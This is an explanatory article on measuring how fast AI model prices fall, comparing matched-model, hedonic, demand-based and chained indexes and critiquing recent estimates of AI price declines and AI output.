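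The software index fell by an average of 5.3 percent a year for 25 years. Between November 2025 and March 2026, it rose about 20 percent, an annual rate of 73 percent. Software makes up only 1.2 percent of the core PCE basket, which excludes food and energy. But according to Barbarino and colleagues, whose note the Federal Reserve published in May 2026, the increase added 0.66 percentage points to core PCE inflation, which was 4.38 percent.

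Part of the problem is that the consumer price index groups software with flash drives, whose prices had risen about 70 percent, while the PCE category doesn't include flash drives. The note's other criticisms concern the matched-model method. Subscription software improves continuously, so there may be no discounted older version still on sale from which to estimate the value of the new features. Many companies also include AI features in a fixed subscription, then raise the subscription price as customers use those features more. The index treats this as a pure price rise, although customers are also getting more AI services.

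Something similar happened earlier with microprocessors. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) found in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that Intel's list prices for existing chips became much less likely to change during the 2000s. Until 2004, the official matched-model index fell faster than their hedonic indexes. From 2009 to 2013, it fell 6 percent a year, while their preferred hedonic index fell 42 percent a year. The BLS began using hedonic regressions for microprocessors in January 2018.

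The last column below is the matched-model log rate divided by the hedonic one, which gives the share of the quality-adjusted fall that the matched-model index recorded. The figures for personal computers come from Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport.

| Product | Matched-model fall per year | Hedonic fall per year | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers, 1989–1992 | 20% | 28% | 68% |
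| Microprocessors, 2009–2013 (Byrne and colleagues) | 6% | 42% | 11% |
| AI, 2025–2026 (Zhu) | 7% | 40% | 14% |
| AI, 2024–2026, unweighted matched models (Zhang and colleagues) | 14% | 71% | 12% |

AI pricing resembles microprocessor pricing after Intel stopped cutting the prices of older chips. The matched-model method worked much better for personal computers, whose prices fell while the same models were still being sold.

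A hedonic regression doesn't always find a hidden price fall. BLS economists tested the method on cloud computing services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google between 2017 and 2019. Amazon's continuing services never changed price, so any measured price change had to come from services entering or leaving. Services did so in two of the eight quarterly comparisons, and the estimated changes, about −3 and +7 percent, were too small to distinguish from zero. As of 2023, according to Zhu, BLS economists were still presenting such models as something the bureau might adopt.

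The cloud test also shows a weakness of regressions with several measures of quality. In the later comparisons, better processor performance seemed to lower the price of Amazon's services. This can happen when characteristics rise and fall together, because the regression can't separate their effects on price. The BLS economists weren't concerned, since they needed only the time effect. That is reasonable while the characteristics keep moving together, but if a new service improves just one of them, the regression may misprice the improvement.

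An agency can also fix part of the problem without replacing the matched-model method. Since 2018, the BLS has replaced older smartphones in its sample with newer ones twice a year, using a hedonic regression to adjust for the difference in quality. Over the first two years, the consumer price index for telephone hardware fell 24 percent, compared with 15 percent without the quality adjustments. The same approach could bring new AI models into an official index soon after launch.

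### Dividing the price by a score

A simpler way to adjust for quality is to divide the price by a measure of performance. Zhu cites a study of Amazon's cloud services by Coyle and Nguyen, who divided prices by Amazon's own unit of computing power. This is reasonable if twice as many units do twice as much work, but benchmark scores don't scale that way. Going from 10 to 20 percent doubles the score, while going from 90 to 95 percent barely changes it but halves the number of mistakes.

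Barbarino and colleagues use benchmark scores to illustrate how much quality might matter for software inflation. In 117 comparisons between successive versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, scores improved by an average of 39.4 percent over roughly four months. They assume that consumer software improved by a quarter as much, which cuts the annual rate of software inflation from 74 percent to 31 percent. If they assume half instead of a quarter and also exclude flash drives, the price rise for the whole category nearly disappears. The result depends mostly on how much of the improvement in AI models carries over to ordinary software, for which they have no direct evidence.

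In the preliminary draft *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) argue that hedonic regressions suit AI poorly because progress comes in jumps instead of steady gains in a stable set of characteristics. They divide the launch prices of leading models by the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). From March 2023 to March 2026, the trend price per token fell 24.5 percent a year, and the ECI-adjusted trend price fell 38.5 percent a year.

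The gap between those rates is larger than the draft's formula can explain. To produce that gap, ECI scores would have to have risen about 23 percent a year, but according to the draft they rose at most 15 points a year from a level of about 130, or roughly 12 percent.

A more basic problem is that the zero point of ECI is arbitrary. Dividing price by the score treats GPT-5, at 150, as 15 percent better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130. If Epoch AI had set them at 50 and 30, the distances between models would be the same, but GPT-5 would count as 67 percent better and the adjusted price would fall much faster. The hedonic regression described above doesn't have this problem, because subtracting 100 from every model's capability changes α but not β or the month effects, and doubling every capability only halves β.

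## Disputes over the hedonic regression

Shifting or stretching the whole capability scale doesn't affect a hedonic index, but misplacing individual models on it does. Zhu's main estimate of the yearly log rate is 0.51, with a range from 0.34 to 0.89 depending on how the regression handles such errors and which benchmarks define the scale.

### Errors in measured capability

Zhu's capability estimates have a median standard error of 0.135, but it exceeds 3 for the worst-measured model.

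Random error of this kind flattens the price gradient. Suppose two models have a true capability of 0 and cost $1, and two others have a capability of 2 and cost $4. The price doubles twice over 2 units of capability, so the gradient is 1 doubling per unit. Now suppose benchmark luck raises the measured capability of one model in each pair by 1 and lowers the other's by 1. The measured capabilities are then −1, 1, 1 and 3, and the best-fitting gradient is 0.5 doublings per unit. A gradient that is too flat shrinks the quality term and makes the price fall look too small.

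Zhu compares three ways of handling the error. The main estimate uses plausible values. Zhu draws 20 possible capabilities for each model from the range consistent with its benchmark scores, runs the regression on each set and combines the results. The final interval then includes the uncertainty about capability, but the gradient is flatter because the draws don't use the information that prices provide about capability. With the draws, the typical gradient was 0.61 times its value without them.

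A simpler approach takes the best estimate of each model's capability and treats it as exact. The third approach, regression calibration, moves each estimate towards the average for models that entered the data in the same month:

calibrated value = average + λ × (estimate − average), where λ = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the model's standard error and τ² is the variance of true capability around the average, which Zhu puts at 0.275. For a model with the median standard error, λ is 0.94, so its capability estimate hardly changes. For a model with a standard error of 1, λ is 0.22, and the estimate moves most of the way to the average.

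The same prices give a yearly log rate of decline of 0.51 with plausible values, 0.75 with regression calibration and 0.89 with point estimates, or falls of 40, 53 and 59 percent. The lowest figure is probably too low if the scale itself is sound, because its known bias is downward. But it isn't clear that 0.75 is better. If the errors were of the kind that calibration assumes, correcting for them should make the gradient steeper than it is with uncorrected point estimates. Instead the typical gradient drops from 1.00 to 0.82, so the assumptions probably don't hold here. Changing the average towards which the estimates move also changes the rate, to 0.63 or 0.79. Zhu concludes that the right treatment can't be determined from the data.

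### The same ranking with different spacing

The choice of benchmarks matters as much as the treatment of error. Dropping the six suspect benchmarks from the ten anchors that link old and new models hardly changes the ranking, but the price then falls much more slowly:

| Treatment of error | Log rate with all ten anchors | Log rate without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 | 0.34 |
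| Regression calibration | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Point estimates | 0.89 | 0.38 |

An invented example shows how the rate can change when the ranking doesn't. Models A and B are on sale in month 1, and C and D replace them in month 2.

| Model | Month | Price | Capability on scale 1 | Capability on scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | $8 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 2 | $1 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 2 | $8 | 5 | 8 |

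Both scales rank the models A, C, B, D from weakest to strongest, and on both, average capability rises by 2 units while average price stays the same. Price doubles three times between $1 and $8. Those doublings are spread over 3 units of capability on scale 1, which gives a gradient of 1 doubling per unit, and over 6 units on scale 2, which gives a gradient of 0.5. The hedonic index therefore halves twice on scale 1, a fall of 75 percent, and once on scale 2, a fall of 50 percent.

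Much the same happened in Zhu's data. With point estimates, dropping the six anchors barely changed the gain in average capability (from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations) but cut the typical gradient from 1.00 to 0.48.

Contamination may still affect the lower rates, because the four remaining anchors are also suspect. Zhu's preferred contamination test, the before-and-after comparison, could examine only three of the ten anchors. It flagged all three, and they are all among the four that remain. Dropping the other six also changes what the scale measures. Five of the six are multiple-choice tests of knowledge or common sense, while the remaining four anchors cover competition mathematics, coding and METR's time horizons. Some of the slowdown may come from this change in subject matter.

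The effect is also uncertain under Zhu's main treatment. With plausible values, dropping the six lowers the rate by 0.17, with a 95 percent interval from a decrease of 0.67 to an increase of 0.32. The central estimates without the six are still about five times the matched-model rate, so the finding that matched models miss most of the decline seems more reliable than any particular estimate of its size.

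### One gradient or several

Zhu's regression produces a time-dummy index. It fits several months together and gives them all the same price gradient. An imputation index uses a separate regression for each month. The statistician picks a set of AI models, estimates their prices with each month's regression, and compares the monthly totals or averages.

The two methods can disagree. In the earlier three-model example, where the gradient dropped from 1 to zero, pricing month 1's models under both regressions gives a fall of 11 percent, and pricing month 2's models gives a fall of 37 percent. The geometric average of these two indexes falls 25 percent, while the time-dummy index falls 17 percent.

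Silver and Heravi (2006), in *The Difference Between Hedonic Imputation Indexes and Time Dummy Hedonic Indexes*, showed that the gap in logs between the two indexes is the product of the change in the gradient and a term that depends mainly on how much average quality changes. If either is near zero, the methods agree. Silver and Heravi recommended imputation when the gradient is unstable and quality is changing. Diewert, Heravi and Silver (2008), in *Hedonic Imputation versus Time Dummy Hedonic Indexes*, analysed the same gap and illustrated it with desktop computers.

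For AI, both the gradient and average capability are changing. With all ten anchors and point estimates, Zhu's gradient fell from 1.24 to 0.63 over the study, while average capability rose by about one standard deviation a year. Zhu's 13-month fits limit the problem because the index uses only the last monthly change from each fit. But each fit's gradient is an average over its 13 months, so it is about five and a half months out of date.

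If the gradient fell steadily, it dropped by about 0.036 a month, so each fit uses a gradient about 0.2 too steep. With capability rising by one standard deviation a year, that adds about 0.2 to the yearly rate. By this rough calculation, an up-to-date gradient would lower the point-estimate rate from 0.89 to about 0.7 and the main estimate from 0.51 to about 0.4. Without the six suspect anchors, the gradient rose from 0.27 to 0.49, so the correction would instead raise the point-estimate rate from 0.38 to about 0.45. The length of the fitting window may therefore explain part of the disagreement between the two sets of anchors.

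Shorter windows would keep the gradient current but estimate it from fewer prices. Zhu's seven-month windows give a rate of 0.31, but they cover July 2024 to July 2026, so the difference from 0.51 also reflects the extra months.

Gorajek (2021), in *Econometric Interpretations of Index Numbers*, defends the time-dummy method. Critics object that the method holds the measure of quality fixed between periods. Gorajek replies that every index formula used by statistical agencies implicitly does the same, and that linking many short comparisons still lets the measure change over the years. This is a good defence of comparing neighbouring months, but a weaker one for a 13-month window in a market where the gradient can halve in a year and a half.

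### Speed, reliability and other missing qualities

A regression on capability alone treats two models with the same score as the same product, even if one answers faster, accepts longer documents or fails less often. The index therefore understates the price fall if these qualities improve over time at no extra charge, and overstates it if cheap new models are slower or less reliable than the models they replace.

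The most important omission from an index of prices per token may be the number of tokens a model needs. Reasoning models score higher partly because they write more, and the index counts the higher score but not the extra tokens. Zhu attributes 47 percent of the February 2025 step to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and 64 percent of the September step to two others, GPT-5 mini and nano. Together, these shares make up about 0.15 of the yearly rate of 0.51. Buyers who had to pay for longer answers saved less than this part of the index suggests.

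The regression also omits qualities of the provider, such as reliable service or a trusted name. It can allow for them by giving each provider its own price level, as long as the provider's advantage stays constant. When Zhu did this on a slightly larger sample than the main one, the yearly rate of decline rose from 0.50 to 0.60, so differences between providers don't explain the decline.

*A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's* (Pakes, 2003) suggests that leaving some features out of the regression may not distort the price index much. In regressions for personal computers from 1995 to 1999, the coefficients jumped from year to year, and the effect of processor speed even changed sign. But the index fell by 15 to 19 percent a year, and adding further features made little difference. Fast machines tended to be better in every respect, so the regression could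 predict their prices without establishing which feature buyers were paying for. This applies only partly to AI, because large models are often both more capable and slower. Leaving out speed could therefore make the regression understate how much price rises with capability.

Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2021), in *Quality Adjustment at Scale*, tested a method that Erickson and Pakes developed to account for product qualities missing from the data. A product that costs more than its listed features predict probably has something else that buyers value. The method regresses each product's price change on its features and on this unexplained premium, then uses the fitted regression to estimate price changes for products that entered or left the market. Compared with a matched-model index, it lowered measured inflation by 2.9 percentage points a year for memory cards and 2.5 for headphones.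 An index based on a time-dummy regression did not differ consistently from the matched-model index.

They also tested the method by leaving out a feature they had data on, such as the storage capacity of memory cards. Its estimates changed little, while those from regressions on price levels were much more sensitive to the omission.

The method wouldn't work well on AI list prices because it relies on the price changes of products that stay on sale, and existing AI models rarely change price. It would therefore predict almost no price change for new or retired models, and the index would be close to the matched-model one. The hidden-feature test is still useful, because a statistician with data on speed and context length could leave each out in turn and see how much the rate changes.

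### How much each model should count

Zhu gives every model equal weight because sales figures are missing for most of them. Gorajek argues that the choice of weights defines which prices an index describes. Equal weights describe the models on offer, token weights describe the average token bought, and spending weights describe the average dollar spent.

A model's share of tokens can be very different from its share of revenue. Suppose customers buy 90 million tokens from a small model at $0.10 per million and 10 million from a large one at $10 per million. The small model has 90 percent of the tokens but only about 8 percent of the revenue.

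In Zhu's check on 56 OpenRouter models, the estimated yearly fall in price was 7-fold with equal weights and 22-fold with token weights. The 95 percent intervals, 1.05 to 2.80 and 1.70 to 4.06 in logs, overlap considerably. A matched-model price index of the same models rose over that year, with or without weighting.

A common objection to weighting is that a model's popularity depends on its price. When a seller cuts the price, the model attracts more customers and gains weight in the regression. Gorajek accepts that this biases the weighted regression as an estimate of the unweighted price change. But the weighted regression is better for someone who wants to know about typical spending, because they aren't trying to estimate the unweighted change.

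A statistical agency that divides AI spending by a price index needs that index to be weighted by spending. Zhu's check and the larger OpenRouter study by Zhang and colleagues both weight their hedonic regressions by tokens, so neither quite meets that need. Until spending data are available, a statistician could calculate the rate with and without models that are both weaker and more expensive than another available model. Leaving out the one such model in the three-model example doubled the calculated fall in price.

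### What a hedonic index says about welfare and cost

Even with perfect data, a hedonic regression would show only what sellers charge for each level of quality. Economists call this a price schedule, following Sherwin Rosen's 1974 analysis of markets where products differ. Buyers' tastes, sellers' costs and competition all affect the schedule, so its slope doesn't directly measure any of them. Pakes describes the predicted price as the expected cost of supplying one more unit plus the expected markup, which depends on what rivals are selling.

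The index can still give a lower bound on how much the cost of living has fallen. Suppose a customer paid $10 for a model of a given quality last year, and the regression estimates that the same quality costs $6 this year. With $4 less income, the customer could buy the same quality and have as much left for everything else as before. They might spend the money differently, perhaps on a better model, but only if that made them better off. Their cost of living for AI has therefore fallen by at least 40 percent.

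This argument, which Pakes sets out, requires the old quality to remain available. That is usually a safe assumption for capability, since nearly everyone prefers more of it, so a better model can replace a retired one. It is less safe for qualities where tastes differ, such as writing style. A customer who loved a retired model's prose may have no good substitute at any price. Pakes suggests checking whether the features of each product that disappears lie within the range still on sale.

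The guarantee also applies only to the index that prices the earlier period's models under the later period's regression. In the three-model example, that index fell by 11 percent and the time-dummy index fell by 17 percent, so the argument doesn't guarantee the extra 6 points. The same caution applies to Zhu, who cites Pakes's bound for a time-dummy index. When the gradient is falling, the index that the argument supports will usually show a smaller decline than the time-dummy index, perhaps nearer the rough figure of 0.4 a year than 0.51.

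The true gain may be far larger than the index shows. Pakes warns that a hedonic index leaves out the benefit to people who would have paid much more than the asking price. If a programmer would pay $1,000 a month for a model that costs $100, the index does not include the $900 monthly gain.

Markups make a price fall harder to explain, though they don't undermine the bound. *Exact Hedonic Price Indexes* shows that a regression can recover the value of each characteristic when prices equal marginal costs, but that markups bias the coefficients. The index can also fall without any improvement in technology when a new rival reduces margins. Roodman and Bye suggest this happens soon after a model first reaches a given level of capability.

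A seller may even strategically price a product below cost for a time. Pakes notes that this makes sense when the seller expects experience to lower its production costs or current customers to attract new ones. The seller earns its markup later in the product's life.

Sellers may also charge different groups of buyers different prices. Shapiro and Aizcorbe's *Implications of Consumer Heterogeneity on Price Measures for Technology Goods* finds that price declines look slower after controlling for buyers' income. Standard indexes can therefore overstate how much the cost of living fell. AI companies that negotiate private rates with large customers could create the same problem, and list prices wouldn't show it.

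### Measuring quality from what people buy

Demand-based indexes avoid benchmarks by inferring quality from sales. If a new model quickly wins a large share of spending, buyers presumably find it good value. Ehrlich and colleagues test several such indexes. One, developed by the economist Robert Feenstra, takes an index of the price changes of continuing products and multiplies it by

(λ₂ / λ₁)^(1/(σ − 1))

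Here λ₁ is the share of spending in the first period that goes to products available in both periods, and λ₂ is the same share in the second period. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch products when relative prices change.

Suppose models that are about to disappear account for 5 percent of spending in one quarter, and new models account for 20 percent in the next. Then λ₁ is 0.95 and λ₂ is 0.80. If σ is 4, the adjustment lowers the index by 5.6 percent. If σ is 2, new models are less like the old ones and add more value, so the index falls by 16 percent. Repeated every quarter, the adjustment lowers the index by 20 percent a year if σ is 4 and by 50 percent if σ is 2, so this method replaces the dispute over capability scores with one over σ.

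This index also assumes that the appeal of continuing products stays the same, which fits AI poorly because old models often remain on sale after most of their customers have left. The CES unified price index, a more general version, allows appeal to change, but two of its three parts give every continuing product equal weight. Products with tiny sales can then move the index a lot, and the result depends on the rule for excluding them. Ehrlich and colleagues say that choosing this rule needs more research.

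Sales can also reflect things other than quality, such as marketing, default settings or the trouble of switching. Every demand-based index needs sales figures for individual products, which are public for marketplaces such as OpenRouter but not for most direct sales. Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) favour a hedonic index that combines each product's price with spending on it, so better sales data would improve an AI price index whether it is demand-based or hedonic.

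### How Zhu found a false price fall

The first version of Zhu's paper included August 2026, the month the source of the prices changed, and reported a yearly log rate of 0.73 instead of 0.51. Those two rates imply that the index fell by about 0.39 in log terms, or nearly a third, in August alone. The largest earlier monthly change was 0.23.

Zhu had already set a rule for deciding whether to keep August. The rule divided the month's new entries into recent releases and older models that had been missing from the data. The older models accounted for only 12 percent of the movement, so August stayed in under the rule.

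The rule tested for the wrong problem, because most of the new listings came from the change of source and many were for models already in the data. Zhu calculated that all the new entries together explained −102 percent of the movement, a sign that the calculation had become meaningless. Matching models by name across the two sources was more informative, showing that 72 percent of the models priced in both months had exactly the same price.

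Zhu broke the rule by leaving out August after seeing the result. This is normally suspicious because a researcher can choose the months that give a preferred answer, but the evidence for excluding August is strong, and Zhu publishes the rate with and without it.

Zhu's first code produced confidence intervals that included negative price levels, which are impossible, and this exposed another mistake. The code ignored the fact that errors in consecutive monthly estimates largely cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other, so the typical standard error was 7.6 times too large.

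### What to publish beside the headline rate

Zhu recommends that an index carry the error in capability into every published figure, show how the results vary with the treatment of that error, and test the spacing of the scale as well as the ranking. This means publishing the rate for each treatment and each reasonable set of anchors, and the price gradient for every month. An imputation index for the same months would show how much the changing gradient affects the rate.

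Readers also need the matched-model rate and the split between the price and quality terms. *Quality-Adjusted Unit Value Index* (Haltiwanger, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) used a similar split to show that a shift towards better models explained a rise in average notebook prices. If nearly all of an AI index's decline comes from the quality term, as in Zhu's, readers know to examine the capability scale most closely. Where sales data exist, the publisher should add rates weighted by tokens and by spending.

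The largest monthly movements should have their own table, naming the models that entered and any change in the source of the prices. The results for slightly different periods should have one too. Starting Zhu's series one month later lowers the yearly rate from 0.51 to 0.43, while fitting a line through all the months instead raises it to 0.58. Old versions should stay available with the reason for each revision, so that someone who used the 0.73 can find out why it changed.

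## Chaining short comparisons into a long series

AI models and benchmarks rarely last long enough for a direct comparison over several years. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model kept only about 4 percent of its early revenue share a year later. Zhu's data include a set of mock competition mathematics problems, released in December 2024, that leading models had saturated before the end of 2026. A long series therefore has to be a chained index, which multiplies comparisons of successive periods. If the price falls to 60 percent of its starting level in the first year and halves in the second, the index ends at 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent of its starting level.

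Errors in the links multiply too, and even accurate links can produce a misleading total.

### Chain drift

Suppose models A and B both cost $1 per million tokens, and customers split their spending evenly between them. A's developer halves A's price for a month, and A's share of spending rises to 90 percent. The price then goes back to $1, and A's share drops to 30 percent before recovering to 50 percent a month later.

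A Törnqvist index, a standard formula for weighted price comparisons, weights each product's price change by its average share of spending in the two periods:

change in log index = sum over products of ½ × (old share + new share) × change in log price

From month 1 to month 2, A's average share is 70 percent and its log price falls by 0.693, so the log index falls by 0.485. From month 2 to month 3, A's log price rises by the same 0.693, but its average share is 60 percent, so the log index rises by only 0.416. The chain ends at 0.93, although both prices are back where they started. The error remains in month 4 because no price changes that month.

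| Month | Price of A | A's share of spending | Chained Törnqvist index | Multilateral index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | $0.50 | 90% | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 3 | $1.00 | 30% | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 4 | $1.00 | 50% | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Economists call this chain drift. When one price changes and then changes back, the drift in the log index is ½ × (share before − share after) × the log price change. The share during the discount cancels out. If A had kept 70 percent of spending after the discount, because new customers stayed, the chain would have ended 7 percent too high instead of 7 percent too low.

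In shops, the usual cause of chain drift is stockpiling. Diewert (2021), in *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem*, gives an example based on Dutch detergent sales, in which a half-price offer raises sales of one product from 10 units to 5,000. Sales then drop to 1 unit before returning to 10. The chained Törnqvist index ends nearly 3 percent too low. A chained Laspeyres index, which uses only the earlier period's shares, ends 87 percent too high, and a chained Paasche index, which uses only the later period's shares, ends 49 percent too low. The Fisher index, the geometric mean of those two, ends 2 percent too low. AI customers can't stockpile tokens, but they can run next month's batch jobs early while a model is cheap.

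Small errors of this kind can add up. *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data* (Fox, Levell and O'Connell, 2025) used records of more than 300 million purchases of food and household goods in Great Britain from 2012 to 2019. A monthly chained Törnqvist index showed prices falling 16 percent over the period, while an index without chain drift showed them rising 2.5 percent. In ten of the 178 product categories, the chained index fell by more than half.

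### Multilateral indexes and splicing

A fixed-base index compares every month directly with the first, so it can't drift. But it can use only products on sale in both months. In the British data, products that people bought in the first month made up 32 percent of spending in the last month, eight years later. For leading AI models, the share would probably fall that far within months. An unweighted index, such as Zhu's, avoids drift caused by changing shares but has the drawbacks of equal weights.

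A multilateral index compares every month with every other month. In the version based on the Törnqvist formula, known as CCDI,

log price level in month t = average, over all months τ, of the log Törnqvist index from τ to t

In the last column of the table above, the index is still slightly low in month 3 because A's share hasn't recovered, but it returns to exactly 1 in month 4, when both prices and shares match those of month 1. A multilateral index is free of chain drift in the sense that its comparisons always multiply together consistently, but it may not return to 1 as soon as prices return to their old levels.

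Each new month of data changes all the averages and so revises earlier index values, which statistical agencies try to avoid. They can instead calculate the index over a rolling window, such as the latest 25 months, and splice each new window onto the previous one at a month that both contain.

Splicing can bring some of the drift back. Suppose the example uses three-month windows and nothing changes in month 5. The index for month 4 is 1.00. The new window covers months 3 to 5 and shows no price change, while the old window showed a 2.3 percent rise from month 3 to month 4. Linking the windows at month 4 keeps the index at 1.00. Linking them at month 3 discards that rise and puts month 5 at 0.977. A mean splice, which takes the geometric mean over every possible linking month, gives 0.988.

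The latest possible link happens to work best here, but the statistician can't know in advance which month will be unusual. Fox and colleagues recommend the CCDI index with a 25-month window and a mean splice, although the choice of splice made little difference with that index. They also tested an approach Diewert favours, which links each month to the earlier month with the most similar prices. This reduced the median drift only from −0.13 to −0.09 percentage points a month.

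AI list prices rarely change and then return to their earlier level, so an index of AI prices has fewer chances to drift than one for groceries. But Fox and colleagues found that product turnover was the best predictor of the drift that remains after splicing, and AI models turn over very fast. Long windows are also hard to use in such a young market, because a 25-month window needs two years of prices before it produces its first monthly change. When Zhu tried windows that long for the hedonic index, the results covered only January to July 2026, and the interval included both rising and falling prices.

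A multilateral index that compares each product only with itself still misses the quality gains from new models. *Scanner Data in the CPI* (de Haan and Daalmans, 2019) combines the CCDI index with hedonic estimates of the missing prices of new and discontinued products, and illustrates the method with televisions from a Dutch retailer. This method would suit AI in principle, but it needs sales figures and a reliable capability scale.

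### Replacing a benchmark

When testers stop using a benchmark, researchers can convert its scores to those of a newer test through models that have taken both, as in the earlier four-model example. The conversion is valid only if several conditions hold:

- Both tests can still tell the overlapping models apart. Models at the ceiling of the old test or the floor of the new one reveal almost nothing about how the scores correspond.
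- The tests measure the same skill, or skills that rise together.
- Testers used comparable tools, prompts and reasoning effort on both.
- The same conversion applies to models outside the overlap. If newer models trained on the old test's questions, a conversion based on them will be wrong for models that did not.

The last condition is the hardest to check, because models outside the overlap have usually taken only one of the tests.

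On Zhu's scale, raising the minimum number of scores for linking old and new models from ten to 20 changed the yearly log rate only from 0.50 to 0.48, even though five candidate benchmarks were within one model of the original minimum. Dropping the six suspect benchmarks lowered the rate substantially. The second condition may also fail. Most pairs of linking benchmarks ranked models similarly, but the weak pairs all involved GSM8K, a test of school mathematics word problems, and older tests of knowledge.

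A constant error in the conversion does not bias a hedonic index, but an error that grows over time biases its rate of decline. Under Zhu's main treatment, one standard deviation of capability typically adds 0.56 to the log price. If the link overstated capability by a further 0.2 standard deviations each year, the log index would fall about 0.11 a year too fast, which is a fifth of the estimated decline.

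Sometimes nobody can convert the scores, because the new test is so much harder that no single level can be measured on both. A statistician can still join the two price series by multiplying the fall on the old test by the later fall on the new one. This requires a different condition: the costs of the two levels must fall at the same rate during the overlap. Here is an invented case where they don't:

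| Month | Cost of the level on the old test | Cost of the level on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| January | $1.00 | not yet reached |
| June | $0.20 | $4.00 |
| September | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| December | no longer tested | $0.25 |

If the two tests are linked in June, the cost falls fivefold on the old test and then 16-fold on the new one, or 80-fold in total. If they are linked in September, it falls tenfold and then fourfold, or 40-fold in total. The results differ because the new level cost 20 times as much as the old one in June but only 10 times as much in September. The linking month doesn't matter if that ratio is stable, but otherwise the statistician should publish results for several linking months. A mean splice, which takes the geometric mean of the two results, would give 57-fold, but it would still combine two different levels of capability.

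### Fixed levels and newly reached levels

In that example, the new level gets cheaper faster than the old one, and Roodman and Bye found that this is generally true of new levels. A chain that keeps switching to the newest level therefore combines a series of steep early price declines.

Their estimates show how large the effect can be. If the yearly fall slows evenly in log terms from 75-fold to 4.7-fold, a single level becomes about 350 times cheaper in its first two years. A chain that always follows the newest level keeps the initial rate throughout and shows a fall of 75 × 75, or about 5,600-fold. Less frequent switching gives results in between:

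| How often the chain moves to a newly reached level | Measured fall over two years |
|---|---|
| Never | 350-fold |
| Once a year | 1,400-fold |
| Every six months | 2,800-fold |
| Continuously | 5,600-fold |

Every link in the last row is correct, but no level of capability became 5,600 times cheaper. If a task cost $1,000 when a model first managed it, the chain implies a cost of 18 cents two years later, but the true figure would be about $2.84. A simple check is to plot the chain beside the levels that lasted for the whole period. If the chain falls faster than all of them, it doesn't describe the price of any fixed level.

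Someone assessing misuse needs the series for a fixed level, starting when a model first reached it, because an attacker needs one particular capability. A buyer deciding whether to adopt a new capability now or wait needs the rate for newly reached levels. A fall of 66 percent in the first quarter means that waiting three months saves about two thirds of the cost. That rate doesn't show whether the buyer's bill will go down, since each new level may start at a higher price than the last.

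A statistical agency needs a mixture of capability levels because it tracks prices for whatever customers were buying at the time. If half of spending went to newly reached levels, with a log rate of 4.32, and half to two-year-old levels, with a log rate of 1.55, a weighted index would fall about 19-fold a year. The agency can reasonably shift the weights to new levels as customers do. But the long series then describes a changing set of purchases, so it is unsuitable for dating when an older capability became affordable.

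### From chained prices to chained output

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) uses a chained price index to estimate how much AI the United States produces. The Bank of Canada published it as a staff paper in June 2026, without endorsing its views. Their main result is that quality-adjusted output grew about 2,290 percent in 2024 and 2,271 percent in 2025, or roughly 24-fold a year.

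The spending estimates start with the electricity that US data centres use for AI. Multiplying the estimated hours each type of chip could run on that electricity by chip rental prices gives spending on AI computing of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. The estimates assume that half of the computing power goes to inference and half to training and research, for lack of data on how companies divide it.

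For inference, they take the lowest price in each performance tier on the marketplace OpenRouter and build a monthly chained Fisher index. A new top tier enters the index a month after its launch. The price per token falls about 35-fold a year. They reduce this to 16-fold because answers to benchmark questions get about 2.2 times longer each year. In 2024, spending on inference rose 2.45-fold while the price fell 16-fold, so the quantity rose about 39-fold. For training, they combine growth in computing power with an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance falls by about two thirds a year, which gives a nearly ninefold rise in output.

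#### Why the base period matters

The 2,290 percent is the simple average of the growth rates for inference (3,798 percent) and training (782 percent). Because the two had equal shares of spending, this average values both years' output at 2023 prices. Using 2024 prices gives lower growth, about 1,340 percent, because inference, which grew faster, had become much cheaper relative to training. A Fisher index, the geometric mean of the two results, gives about 1,750 percent. The headline figure of more than 2,000 percent therefore depends on using 2023 prices.

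The choice matters more over longer periods. From 2023 to 2025, the same growth rates imply that output rose about 790-fold at 2023 prices but only about 150-fold at 2025 prices. Chaining avoids having to choose one year's prices for the whole period, but the chained quantities then no longer add up:

| | 2023 spending ($ billion) | 2025 output in 2023 dollars ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 18.46 | 27,730 |
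| Training | 18.46 | 1,450 |
| Sum of the two | 36.92 | 29,180 |
| Chained Fisher total | 36.92 | 12,660 |

The sum is more than twice the chained total because it values all the extra inference at 2023 prices. The chained total gives later growth in inference less weight because inference was cheaper by then. Subtracting chained quantities, or calculating one as a share of another, gives wrong results for the same reason.

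Korinek and McKelvey also estimate an "AI GDP", which treats AI as a separate economy that sells its services and buys in electricity and labour. It came to $251 billion in 2025 at current prices, but $31.2 trillion in 2023 dollars, roughly the size of the US economy. The larger figure is an estimate of what the AI output of 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices. Hardly anyone would have bought that much at those prices, so the figure doesn't mean that AI produced half of what Americans consumed. With 2025 as the base year, the same index puts AI GDP at $251 billion in 2025 and only $337 million in 2023, although its actual value in 2023 was $42 billion. The growth rate is the same with either base, so it is safer to quote than the dollar amounts.

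#### The case for and against these estimates

Spending figures can miss a large increase in what AI produces. Brookings' *Counting AI* points out that if a model's useful output doubles while its recorded cost stays the same, official statistics understate real output. It suggests experimental software price indexes that use benchmark scores. Korinek and McKelvey's method starts from computing power, so it also counts free chatbots, which generate no sales revenue. They argue that governments need such estimates to plan for a future in which AI replaces workers and reduces wage tax revenue.

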